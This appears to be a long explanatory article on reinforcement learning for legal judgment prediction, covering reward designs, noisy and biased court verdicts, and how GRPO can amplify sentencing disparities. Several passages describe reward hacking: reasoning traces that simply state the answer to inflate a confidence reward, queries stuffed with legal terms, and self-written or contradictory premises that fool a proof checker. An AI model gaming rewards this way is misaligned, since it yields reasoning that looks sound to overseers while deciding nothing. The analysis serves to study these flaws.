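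The table shows the effect of this change on a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Teacher's instructions | Sentence score after fine-tuning | Sentence score after JPO | Correct response to edited facts after JPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to start from the answer | 0.404 | 0.522 | 0.60 |
| Work forwards from the facts | 0.422 | 0.551 | 0.83 |

With backward explanations, the model responded correctly to edited facts only 60% of the time, even after JPO. The model fine-tuned on forward explanations scored 61% without reinforcement learning. JPO's rewards thus did not make up for poor examples, which is unsurprising if those rewards depend so little on the content of the reasoning. Even with the better instructions, the teacher knows the decision, so its explanations can still be rationalisations arranged like an argument.

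### Rewarding reasoning that raises confidence

Legal∆, the method that Dai and colleagues developed, doesn't need a list of issues or statistics about past cases. It measures how much more confident the model is in its answer with the reasoning than without it. The measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model assigns to tokens before it converts them into probabilities:

∆Q = average logit of the answer with the reasoning − average logit of the same answer without it

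reward for the answer = correctness × σ(0.2 × ∆Q)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reasoning doesn't change the logits, ∆Q is 0 and a correct answer keeps half its reward. If ∆Q is 5, the answer keeps about 73%, and if ∆Q is −5, it keeps about 27%. An answer with no credit for correctness gets no reward, however confident the model becomes.

Multiplying the two parts helps GRPO because the rewards can differ even when every answer in a group is correct. Training then continues to favour some reasoning traces over others.

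Dai and colleagues tested what happened when they removed this part of the reward from the training of a 14-billion-parameter model:

| Task | Legal∆ | Ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 85.56 | 85.09 |
| Charges | 62.79 | 61.69 |
| Sentences | 67.10 | 56.20 |
| Comparing similar cases | 72.40 | 69.60 |
| Calculating amounts of money | 79.40 | 79.80 |
| Average | 73.45 | 70.48 |

Performance on sentences improved by almost 11 points, the other gains were small, and performance on amounts of money got slightly worse. The paper doesn't explain why rewarding confidence should help so much with one task. It also doesn't include lawyers' ratings of the reasoning.

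The simplest way to exploit this reward is to state the answer in the reasoning. If a trace ends with "the charge is therefore intentional injury", the model will assign a very high probability to the same charge in the answer, whether or not the preceding argument makes sense. Dai and colleagues also gave the reasoning to a separate model and found that Legal∆'s traces raised the probability it assigned to the correct answer. A trace that only states the correct answer could have the same effect.

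Confidence is also a questionable goal in law. Even when an argument that takes the other side seriously is better than a one-sided one, it may leave a model less certain. Legal∆ would then give the better argument a lower reward.

∆Q can also rise without any change in the model's predictions. Adding the same number to the logits of all possible tokens leaves every probability unchanged, but it raises ∆Q if it happens only when the model reads the reasoning. Dai and colleagues split ∆Q into the change in the answer's probability and a second part, which they interpret as a measure of how decisive the model has become. In this case, only the second part increases. A version that used only the change in probability would avoid this problem, but not the problem of traces that state the answer.

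### Rewarding better searches

A model that can look up the law may fail because it searches for the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues built LegalEvolver to address this. The model can search law articles, precedents, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines before it predicts a judgment, and it receives a reward for the quality of each query.

Suppose a defendant borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. A search for the elements of fraud is too general, because the choice between fraud and theft depends on what the victim intended when handing over the phone. A better query includes the borrowed phone, the escape, and the question of whether the victim gave up the property.

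Yang and colleagues derive their scoring criteria from the model's own attempts. They sample several attempts at the same case and sort them into three groups: fully correct, correct on the articles and charge but not the prison term, and wrong on an article or the charge. A strong language model then compares the queries in a better attempt with those in a worse one and proposes criteria that distinguish them. The researchers merge similar criteria, test them on other pairs of attempts, and keep the ones that reliably favour the better attempt. This produces 12 rubrics, one for each combination of the four legal sources and the three pairs of groups.

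During training, a language model scores each query 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 on every criterion in the relevant rubric. The query's overall score is a weighted average of these scores, and the rubric reward is the average over all queries. Suppose a rubric has two criteria with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A query that scores 2/3 and 1 on them gets 0.8 overall. If the only other query gets 1/3 overall, the rubric reward is about 0.57. The program multiplies this reward by a weight and adds it to the rewards for the outcome and the format.

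This gives the model useful feedback even when its prediction is wrong. It can also distinguish between errors, because a wrong prison term and a wrong charge usually come from problems with different searches. As the model improves, most of its queries may satisfy the original criteria, which then no longer separate good queries from bad. Yang and colleagues therefore revise the rubrics after each round of training, using attempts by the latest policy. They report that training with rubrics worked better than fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, and that revising the rubrics worked better than keeping them fixed.

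Comparing attempts at the same case prevents easy cases from making their queries look good. But the comparisons still judge attempts by whether they agree with the court. If a court's decision is unusual, the criteria may favour searches that happened to come before a lucky prediction. Testing the criteria on other pairs reduces this risk, though it wouldn't remove a pattern that occurs in many decisions.

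The rubric reward also has loopholes. It is averaged over searches, so a policy can raise it by making one excellent search and stopping, even if a second, weaker search would have found something important. A policy might also fill its queries with facts and legal terms that raise the scoring model's ratings without improving the search results. The rubrics apply only to the queries, so a model can find the right sentencing guideline, misread it and still receive full marks for the search.

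### Answers that need no court

Researchers can work out the answers to some legal questions, including many calculations, from the law itself. *LexPam* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to such calculations of legal amounts. Chinese labour law, for instance, entitles some workers who lose their jobs to one month's pay for each year of service. A remaining period of six months or more counts as a full year, and a shorter one earns half a month's pay. A worker with three years and four months of service and a monthly wage of 8,000 yuan would therefore receive 3.5 × 8,000 = 28,000 yuan. A program can check this amount without using a court judgment.

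Rewarding a correct amount can still reinforce a wrong method. A model that rounded the length of service to the nearest half-year would also calculate 28,000 yuan. For a worker with three years and one month of service, the same method would give 24,000 yuan, but the correct amount is still 28,000. Researchers can catch such mistakes by choosing training examples in which common errors lead to different answers. Choosing such examples is much easier with a formula than with real verdicts.

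Someone also has to settle the harder questions before anything can be calculated. In this example, the worker's right to compensation may depend on why the employment ended, and the employer may dispute the length of service or the wage. A model could become very good at calculating compensation without learning to decide who is entitled to it.

Formal logic could extend automatic checking from the final number to the argument. *Closing the Loop* already uses a verifier to score translations of law into a formal language. A more ambitious proposal would have the model prove its legal conclusion from a formal version of the statute and the facts. A proof kernel, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, would supply the reward. Proof assistants such as Lean already check mathematical proofs this way.

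For Article 234, the formal rule might state that a person commits intentional injury if they act intentionally and unlawfully, and the act harms someone's body. The model would have to prove each condition before it could find the defendant guilty. A trace that skipped intent would fail, even if the court had convicted the defendant. This check would keep the model from skipping steps, which an outcome-only reward allows, and it wouldn't need a language model to judge the argument.

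But a kernel checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. If the model can write its own premises, it can assume that the defendant acted intentionally. It could also introduce a contradiction, such as a defendant who is both under 14 and over 18. In the logic that most proof assistants use, anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel would accept proofs of both guilt and innocence.

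Lawyers could prevent this by writing the premises in advance and not letting the model change them. But before training began, they would then have to decide what in many cases the parties went to court to settle, such as whether a push was intentional, an injury serious or a penalty excessive.

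## What wrong and inconsistent rulings do to training

An outcome reward treats the recorded decision as the right answer. Sometimes that decision is wrong, either because a program extracted it incorrectly from the judgment or because the court made a mistake, and researchers call these errors label noise. In other cases, two competent judges would decide the same facts differently, so the recorded decision is only one of several defensible answers. Errors and disagreements that favour no particular side mostly weaken what a model learns from verdicts, but a model can learn those that consistently favour one side as a pattern.

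### Bad records, bad rulings and close cases

Extraction errors are the easiest to find, since anyone can compare the record with the judgment. Lee and colleagues corrected LEGIT's 300 test cases by hand but left the training cases as a language model had produced them. One of the 50 training cases they inspected was unanswerable. A rate of 2% would mean about 480 unanswerable cases in the whole training set, but with a sample this small the true rate could be as high as 10%.

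Lee and colleagues also checked the 306 legal issues in those 50 cases. Of these, 5.2% included a party's claim that had no basis in the facts, 0.7% contained no meaningful claim or conclusion, and 0.3% duplicated another issue. They consider the language model's errors minor because an expert could still work out the right order.

This inspection tested whether the dataset records the cases accurately, but it could not show whether the courts decided them correctly. LEGIT consists of district court judgments, which higher courts can reverse, and the filters that Lee and colleagues describe don't remove reversed judgments. To estimate how many rulings are wrong, lawyers would have to decide a sample of cases themselves, preferably from the original evidence. Reversal rates are a poor substitute because losing parties don't appeal every case.

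A reference answer can also be correct but incomplete. Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Supreme Court decisions that courts cite for the same rule about cancelling a debtor's transfers, though each judgment cites only one or two of them. A reward for matching the court's citations would give no credit for most of the correct alternatives, so Lee and colleagues left citations out of the score.

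For some cases it is hard to say that any answer is wrong. *VERDICT* (Liao, Qin et al., 2026) describes a man drinking at a public barbecue stall who felt provoked when a stranger looked at him and hit the stranger with a beer bottle, causing a minor injury. The correct label is picking quarrels and provoking trouble, under Article 293, because the attack disturbed public order. Two of the systems the paper compares chose intentional injury under Article 234, and one of those had found precedents under both articles. A judge might well give more weight to the injury.

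Judges have even more room to differ on sentences. Liao and colleagues developed a system in which several language models draft and review a judgment. It predicted the right charge in 82.4% of its CAIL2018 test cases but the right range of prison terms in only 39.8%. Disagreement between judges could explain part of this gap, but so could facts missing from the case descriptions or a model that is bad at sentencing. Having several judges sentence the same written cases would help separate these explanations.

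### How much noise GRPO tolerates

A checker can make two kinds of error. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative rejects a right one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two error rates into one number:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is the chance that the checker accepts a right answer minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A perfect checker has a J of 1. When J is 0, the checker is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, and when J is below 0, it is more likely to accept the wrong one.

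Under GRPO, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad and colleagues use this to calculate how p, the policy's share of wrong answers to a question, changes during training. In the simplest version, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the result is:

rate of change of p = −(learning rate) × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

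If J is positive, p falls, and if J is negative, p rises. If J is zero, p does not change systematically. A noisy checker with a positive J therefore slows learning, but the policy should still reach the right answers given enough time. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5 as with a perfect checker. The last two factors make learning slow when the policy is almost always right or almost always wrong.

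To test the theory, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python programming problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They deliberately corrupted the test results, deciding at random for each rollout whether to change its reward. The model initially solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on its first attempt. After two passes through the training data, averaged over five runs, the results were:

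| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The threshold matches the theory's prediction. A model can still learn from a checker that rejects 70% of correct answers, but training with a checker only slightly worse than chance destroys almost all of the model's ability.

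At the same J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula above explains this better than Rad and colleagues' formula for the end of training. They connect the result with that formula, but it predicts the opposite. When the policy starts out right only 13% of the time and the checker rejects most right answers, nearly every reward is 0, so σ is small and dividing by it enlarges the updates. At that starting point, σ is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so the formula above predicts that the policy will learn more than twice as fast with the false negatives.

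The noisy runs also finished below the clean one, and two passes were too few to show whether they would have caught up. Rad and colleagues had switched off the penalty for drifting from the reference model. They predict from their analysis that with the penalty on, training settles at a balance point, where a lower J leaves more wrong answers. Lee and colleagues used this penalty for LEGIT, as Kang and colleagues did for JPO, so wrong verdicts could lower a legal model's final accuracy as well as slow its training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reaches a similar conclusion about random errors in general.

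If a verdict has two possible outcomes and 10% of verdicts are wrong at random, both error rates are 10% and J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. A language model that compares the prediction with the verdict adds its own errors. If its J is 0.7 and its errors are independent of the court's, the combined J is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

### Correcting the reward

If researchers know the error rates, they can adjust the reward to cancel the noise on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use this formula:

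corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the corrected reward is (1 − 0.1) / 0.7, or about 1.29, for an accepted answer and (0 − 0.1) / 0.7, or about −0.14, for a rejected one. The checker accepts a right answer 80% of the time, so the average corrected reward for a right answer is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. The average for a wrong answer is 0. Because the formula divides by J, which is 0.7 here, the rewards become large and erratic as J approaches zero.

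GRPO would undo this correction, because the correction subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, and GRPO cancels both constants when it calculates advantages. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the correction after calculating advantages.

The second method needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies the update for an accepted answer by that rate and the update for a rejected answer by the rate minus 1. At a 20% rate, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8, so the policy learns mainly by making rejected answers less likely. The weights for a right answer average to zero because it is accepted 80% of the time and rejected 20% of the time.

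Cai and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics. In one experiment, the checker wrongly rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 20.3% before training and 17.6% after training on the noisy rewards. With the two corrections, it averaged 31.2% and 31.9%. The gains were smaller with a real rule-based checker. The researchers estimated its false-negative rate by having another language model recheck a sample of rejected answers, and the second method then improved the average scores of four models by 1.4 to 2.4 points.

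Estimating how often verdicts are wrong would require lawyers to recheck a sample. This could work where the law gives a clear answer, but on close cases the lawyers might disagree with each other as much as with the court.

### One wrong verdict, eight wrong rewards

Both papers mostly assume that the checker errs independently on each response, but a wrong verdict misgrades every rollout for that case. In the earlier example of eight rollouts, six correctly named intentional injury and two named negligent injury. If the court had wrongly recorded negligent injury, the two wrong rollouts would each have an advantage of +1.73 and the six right ones −0.58. Each advantage has the same size as under the correct verdict but the opposite sign, so training pushes the policy equally hard in the wrong direction.

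If cases have two possible outcomes and a share e of verdicts is wrong, with the errors spread evenly over similar cases, the average update is 1 − 2e times what it would be with correct verdicts. With 10% of verdicts wrong, the average update is 80% as large. At 50%, it is zero and the model stops learning. Rad and colleagues found the same threshold.

Experiments in which the reward is wrong for every answer to a question are fairly reassuring. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues, using PPO rather than GRPO, reversed the rewards for a share of mathematics questions. With 40% reversed, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. With 50% reversed, it did not learn. A Llama model collapsed at only 30%, so the tolerance varies between models.

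Shared errors may do less harm than separate ones. In programming experiments by Plesner and colleagues, also described by Gupta and Joshi, reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups left the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run. Reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One possible reason is that when all the rollouts agree, a shared error still gives them equal rewards and so has no effect, whereas a separate error would reward one of them differently from the rest.

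A wrong verdict causes the same error in the reward every time the policy returns to the case, so the error doesn't average out over repeated rollouts. A checker that errs at random, by contrast, will probably grade the next rollout correctly. Only correct verdicts in similar cases can counteract a wrong one. Common offences have thousands of these, but if a rare offence has only three cases in the dataset, two wrong verdicts are enough to reverse what the policy learns.

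Correcting the reward doesn't help with an individual case either. At the rates in the example above, the two rollouts that match the wrong verdict would still each get a corrected reward of 1.29, while the six correct rollouts would each get −0.14.

### When the wrong label matches nothing

A wrong label often does less damage when there are many possible charges. Suppose the charge in the same case was wrongly recorded as fraud. None of the eight rollouts names fraud, so they all earn zero for the charge. This part of the reward then provides no training signal, so it makes the policy neither better nor worse at choosing charges.

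Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which this effect was large. The researchers had no reference answers, so they used the most common answer in each group as the label. At the start of training, only 37% of these labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct because wrong answers seldom matched a wrong label.

Courts' mistakes are unlikely to be this harmless. A court that gets a charge wrong will usually choose a closely related offence, and the policy is likely to confuse the same two offences. If it does, some rollouts will match the court's mistake. Zhu and colleagues tested a similar situation in mathematics, using a model's own wrong answers as labels. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were meant to be wrong. Correcting for the noise failed even with the true error rates, and only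 rechecking the labels solved the problem.

Wrong verdicts may also be concentrated in the cases that matter most for training. GRPO learns only from cases on which the rollouts earn different rewards, and these are often close cases that courts find difficult too. Suppose courts wrongly decided 2% of 800 easy cases, on which all the rollouts agree, and 20% of 200 hard cases, on which the rollouts disagree. The error rate is then 5.6% across the whole dataset but 20% among the cases that change the policy.

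### When courts disagree

Suppose no court has made a mistake, but courts grant 60% of claims that look alike in the descriptions the model receives. A policy that always predicts "granted" gets an average reward of 0.60. One that predicts "granted" 60% of the time, matching the courts' rate, averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Training therefore favours always predicting "granted".

Always predicting success is sensible if the aim is to be right as often as possible. But someone deciding whether to sue needs to know that such claims fail 40% of the time, and the trained policy's answers don't show this. Sampling it repeatedly doesn't reveal the failure rate either, because it has learned to give the same answer every time. The rewards would also be identical if every one of these claims deserved to succeed and courts had wrongly dismissed 40% of them, so an outcome-only reward can't distinguish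 disagreement between courts from error.

For prison terms, the result depends on the formula. Suppose courts impose 12 months in half of a set of similar cases and 24 months in the other half. JPO's sentence reward, with k = 3, gives:

| Prediction | Court imposes 12 months | Court imposes 24 months | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 18 months | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
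| 24 months | 0.05 | 1 | 0.52 |

The policy does best by predicting the lower sentence. It would switch to 24 months only if courts imposed that sentence in more than about 55% of the cases. Predicting the average, 18 months, earns the least reward, because the reward falls quickly as the prediction moves away from the court's sentence.

JPO also rewards typical sentences, but this doesn't change the result. If sentences for the charge average 18 months with a standard deviation of 6, and the outcome terms have equal weights, predicting 12 months adds about 0.153 to the total from the two rewards together, and predicting 18 months adds about 0.128.

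When judges disagree, the sentence the model recommends depends on which formula the researchers choose. For the same verdicts, a penalty based on the squared error would favour 18 months, while LegalOne's 10% margin would make 12 and 24 months equally good.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

One remedy is to have the model state a probability and reward it for being accurate about its own uncertainty. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, uses the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. As a reward, it can be written as:

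reward = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the court grants the claim and 0 if it doesn't. In the example where courts grant 60% of claims, always stating 100% earns an average reward of 0.60, stating 50% earns 0.75, and stating 60% earns 0.76, the highest possible average. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no other statement earns a higher average than the true probability.

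GRPO can favor overconfidence even when the reward favors honest probabilities. Suppose courts grant 60% of claims like this one, and four of eight rollouts state a 60% chance of success while the other four state 100%. If the court grants the claim, the two groups receive rewards of 0.84 and 1, and if it dismisses the claim, they receive 0.64 and 0. The overconfident rollouts lose much more when they are wrong than they gain when they are right, but dividing by the standard deviation across all eight rollouts turns both differences into advantages of +1 and −1. Over many such claims, the overconfident rollouts have an average advantage of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and the others have −0.2.

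Leaving out the division solves the problem in this example, because the overconfident rollouts then average −0.08 and the honest ones +0.08. Gupta and Joshi mention a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits it. Researchers who want honest probabilities from a legal model would therefore have to change the training algorithm as well as the reward.

The same approach could work for sentences if the model assigned a probability to each range of prison terms. In the example above, it could assign 50% to the range containing 12 months and 50% to the one containing 24. However, the differences in reward can be small, as with the 0.76 for stating 60% and the 0.75 for stating 50%, so the policy may need many similar cases to learn the right probability. Even a perfectly calibrated model's probabilities would only reflect how often courts reach a result, including by mistake.

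### Testing this on legal models

It is unclear whether anyone has measured how noisy verdicts affect reinforcement learning in law. The experiments on noise described here used mathematics and programming, where researchers know the right answers and can corrupt them by a chosen amount. In Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

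An experiment on legal cases could start with those where a panel of lawyers agrees with the court. Researchers would substitute wrong verdicts in 10%, 20% and 40% of the training cases, keeping each case's wrong verdict the same for every rollout, and test the models on cases with correct verdicts. They could compare random wrong charges with wrong charges similar to the correct one to find out how much it matters whether the model makes the same mistakes as the courts.

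Researchers should also train one model on random rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains from random rewards were mostly absent in other model families, and researchers still disagree about the cause. Without this comparison, they could mistake an improvement after training on noisy verdicts for evidence that the model had learned from the verdicts.

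## How patterns in rulings become dispositions of the model

Random mistakes in verdicts tend to cancel out over many similar cases, but systematic mistakes don't, and a model that reproduces them earns a higher reward. This bias can then become a disposition, a stable tendency of the trained model across cases, such as harshness towards one group of defendants.

### From a 10-point gap to a 100-point gap

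Suppose two groups of defendants of equal size come to court on identical facts. Courts convict 45% of the first group and 55% of the second, and the case description shows which group a defendant belongs to. The policy earns a reward of 1 for matching the verdict and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Convictions in the first group | Convictions in the second group | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict everyone | 100% | 100% | 0.500 |
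| Copy the courts' rates | 45% | 55% | 0.505 |
| Decide by group | 0% | 100% | 0.550 |

The policy maximizes its reward by acquitting everyone in the first group and convicting everyone in the second, which turns the courts' gap of 10 percentage points into one of 100. This earns only 0.05 more reward per case than ignoring the group, but nothing in the reward penalizes it.

GRPO pushes the policy this way from any starting point. If a share p of the rollouts for a first-group case convict, the average advantage of a conviction is

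(0.45 − 0.55) × √((1 − p)/p)

This is negative for every p between 0 and 1. When the policy convicts 45% of the time, as the courts do, the value is about −0.11, so training keeps pushing the conviction rate below 45%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same verdicts would ideally stop at 45%, because it trains the model to give each outcome a probability equal to its observed frequency. Someone who took only the fine-tuned model's most probable answer would still see a 100-point gap, but the model's probabilities would show how close the cases were.

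More data of the same kind makes the problem worse. A 10-point difference between groups could easily be chance with 100 cases from each, but with 10,000 from each, the pattern is clear enough for a policy to learn reliably.

The calculation assumes that training reaches the highest possible reward and that no penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. With the usual penalty, and leaving aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the best policy satisfies

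odds of conviction = starting odds × exp(extra expected reward for convicting / penalty weight)

For the second group, the extra reward is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. If the starting odds are even and the penalty weight is 0.04, as in DeepSeekMath, the policy convicts about 92% of the second group and 8% of the first. At JPO's weight of 0.001, the penalty makes almost no difference. Dividing by the standard deviation widens the gap further, while stopping training early narrows it.

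The facts of real cases also limit the effect. If 80% of cases are clear and courts treat both groups alike in them, the 45/55 split appears only in the other 20%. The courts' overall gap is then 2 percentage points, and the policy's is 20. The policy amplifies a disparity only where the group changes which outcome is more likely. If courts convicted 80% of one group and 90% of the other on indistinguishable facts, the policy would predict conviction for everyone, and the gap would disappear.

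The same can happen with prison terms. Suppose courts choose between 12 and 24 months, and impose 24 on half of one group and 60% of the other. The average sentences differ by 1.2 months. Under JPO's sentence reward, a model earns the highest expected reward by predicting 12 months for the first group and 24 for the second, because predicting 24 earns more on average only when courts impose it in more than about 55% of cases.

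### Disparities in Chinese criminal judgments

Chinese courts, which supply much of the training data, do show differences of this kind. In drug cases from Yunnan Province, Hou and Truex (2022), in *Ethnic Discrimination in Criminal Sentencing in China*, found that minority defendants received sentences about 2.1 to 7.5 months longer than Han defendants who had committed similar crimes. Jiang and Kuang (2018), in *Hukou Status and Sentencing*, found that courts were more likely to imprison migrants from the countryside than urban defendants, especially where there were many migrants. (Hukou is China's system of household registration.)

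CAIL2018 leaves out the part of the judgment that describes the parties, which removes some cues to a defendant's background. But the facts can still mention a home village, a job or a name that suggests an ethnic group.

Disparities also change over time. *Ethnic Disparity in Criminal Sentences* reports a larger ethnic gap in western provinces and for more serious crimes. It also finds that a reform of China's sentencing guidelines effectively eliminated the gap. A model trained on judgments from before the reform could therefore reproduce the earlier gap.

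Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Equality before the Law*, measured sentencing differences within CAIL2018. To illustrate such differences, they describe two people who each stole a phone worth 4,000 yuan, one in a snack bar and the other in a restaurant in a different region. One was sentenced to six months and the other to nine.

To measure this on a larger scale, the researchers trained a separate model on judgments from each of seven regions, then had all seven models predict prison terms for the same cases. Their score is the average standard deviation of the seven predictions, relative to the spread of actual prison terms, so 0 means complete agreement. As a baseline, they randomly split one region's cases into seven parts and repeated the procedure. They also compared a model trained on male defendants with one trained on female defendants.

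| Offence | Seven regions | Seven random parts of one region | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 0.376 | 0.262 | 0.220 |
| Fraud | 0.457 | 0.371 | 0.216 |
| Drug trafficking | 0.487 | 0.304 | 0.182 |
| Traffic offence | 0.553 | 0.127 | 0.251 |
| Picking quarrels and provoking trouble | 0.698 | 0.145 | 0.351 |

The second column shows how much the models disagree for reasons unrelated to region. Such reasons account for much of the disagreement on theft but little of it on picking quarrels, which makes sense because that offence has such vague limits. The regional differences barely changed between 2013–2015 and 2016–2018.

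Wang and colleagues conclude that gender matters much less than region. Their numbers exaggerate the contrast, because the standard deviation of two predictions is typically about a third smaller than that of seven predictions with the same underlying spread. The comparison by gender also lacks a random baseline, and the score doesn't show which sex received longer sentences.

If a policy can infer the region from place names or local wording, an outcome reward encourages it to be severe where the courts are severe. If it can't, it learns one level of severity for the whole country, weighted toward the regions with the most cases in the dataset. JPO would reinforce that level twice, because Kang and colleagues calculate the typical sentence for each charge from the same training data.

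### Cases that never become labels

The mix of cases in a dataset depends on what courts publish. Wu and Yang (2026), in *Missing Cases in China’s Courts*, estimate how much is missing from China Judgments Online by using the fact that courts number their cases in order. The method resembles one that Allied statisticians used in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from serial numbers:

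estimated total = highest number seen + (highest number seen / number of cases seen) − 1

If one division of a court published 60 judgments in a year and the highest case number among them was 90, it probably handled about 90 cases, so about two-thirds are public. Wu and Yang checked their estimates against 110 known totals and found median errors of 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative ones.

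From 2013 to 2018, courts published an estimated 68% of criminal cases, 57% of administrative cases and 40% of civil cases. Many coastal provinces published a larger share than western ones. If two regions each hear 100,000 theft cases, and one publishes 80% of them and the other 40%, the first supplies two-thirds of the labels and has twice the influence on what the policy learns.

Chinese courts have since become less open. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's top court pledges more transparency after sharp drop*, the Supreme People's Court acknowledged that uploads of court documents fell from 19.2 million in 2020 to 5.1 million in 2023. Wu and Yang report a partial recovery since 2024, but it is unclear which regions and kinds of case have recovered.

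More than 600,000 criminal judgments also disappeared from the site in 2020 and 2021. *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (Liebman, Stern and colleagues, 2023) describes a "sensitivity contagion", in which a few sensitive cases led officials to remove whole categories of crime, even though most cases in those categories were routine. CAIL2018 predates these deletions, but in a newer dataset taken from the site, a removed offence might never appear as a label. The policy would then earn no charge reward for naming that offence, and would learn to name a different one.

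Missing cases distort the labels most when publication depends on the outcome. *Beyond Guilt* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that existing Chinese datasets for judgment prediction, including CAIL2018, contain only guilty verdicts. A rollout that acquits therefore never earns the charge reward. Training makes acquittal less likely whenever another rollout for the same case names the recorded charge.

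Earlier classifiers had difficulty predicting innocence. *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (2022) removed a necessary element of the crime, such as intent, from the facts. The models then gave innocence a higher probability but still predicted the original charge most of the time.

Settlement and withdrawal create a similar problem in civil cases. Suppose 100 workers file complaints that look equally strong, and 60 of their employers settle because they have no good defence. If the other 40 workers go to court and half of them win, such a claim appears from the verdicts to have an even chance. A worker who relied on a model trained on those verdicts might settle for far too little.

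### Bias in models that received only prompts

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest audit of models on Chinese criminal cases. It produced 177,100 versions of the facts from 1,100 judgments by changing one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. It left out crimes for which a detail could matter legally, as a defendant's occupation could in a bribery case.

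For each model, the researchers tested whether changing a detail consistently moved the predicted prison terms in one direction. They tested 96 changes, of which about ten would appear significant by chance at the 10% level. In 14 of the 15 models, there were too many significant results to attribute to chance.

Many of the biases matched those that earlier research had found in courts. When the defendant's sex made a difference, models were generally more lenient towards women, and when household registration did, they tended to be harsher towards rural defendants. Some models also responded to a party's sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments seldom mention, so court records can't be the only source of bias.

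More accurate models tended to show more biases. Hu and colleagues see this as a sign that models become more accurate partly by learning the courts' prejudices, as we would expect from the 45/55 calculation. But predictions were wrong by about 65 months on average, so even the better models were poor at sentencing. The researchers also counted significant biases rather than comparing their size. A bias can be harder to detect when a model's answers are erratic, and Hu and colleagues found fewer biases in less consistent models.

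Models can also react to information unrelated to the parties. Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, tested how public opinion affects models' predictions in 10,000 Chinese labour disputes. They collected 309,642 comments from the video platform Douyin and summarised them by topic, including the number of comments and the share that were negative. Five models then predicted compensation with and without these summaries. The table shows how far the predictions exceeded the courts' awards on average.

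| Model | Without public opinion | With public opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Farui-plus | 85% | 287% |
| ChatGLM-4-9B | 126% | 146% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 40% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82% | 165% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 78% |

The averages rose for all five models, but public opinion may not be the only reason. Xie and colleagues write that the summaries replaced the original judicial context in the prompt, so the models may also have lost useful information. A better comparison would add neutral statistics of the same length and leave the context unchanged. The effect also varied by occupation. For service and sales workers, Farui-plus fell from 416% above the courts' awards to 66% above.

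Neither study trained a model on verdicts. They show that models respond to details that shouldn't matter, which gives reinforcement learning something to amplify.

### An experiment before and after training

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a model's bias or severity before and after reinforcement learning on verdicts, or tested whether such training changes its answers to moral questions. The claim that training on biased rulings makes a model biased is therefore still a prediction derived from the reward.

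Researchers could test whether a model learns a bias from rulings by adding one of known size to the training data. They would randomly assign an irrelevant detail, such as a home province, to the defendants in the training cases. They would then make two copies of the data and, in one of them, lengthen some of the prison sentences for defendants from one province. After training the same fine-tuned model on each copy with reinforcement learning, they would swap the province in new cases and compare the predictions.

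If the calculation holds, the model's gap should exceed the gap in the labels and grow faster when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker. Further fine-tuning a third model on the biased labels, without reinforcement learning, would show how much of the gap comes from imitation alone.

The researchers could then repeat the audit by Hu and colleagues on a model before and after training on real verdicts. This test would change only irrelevant facts, unlike JPO's edited cases, which changed decisive ones. Comparing the average predicted term for the same cases would also show whether the model had become more severe.

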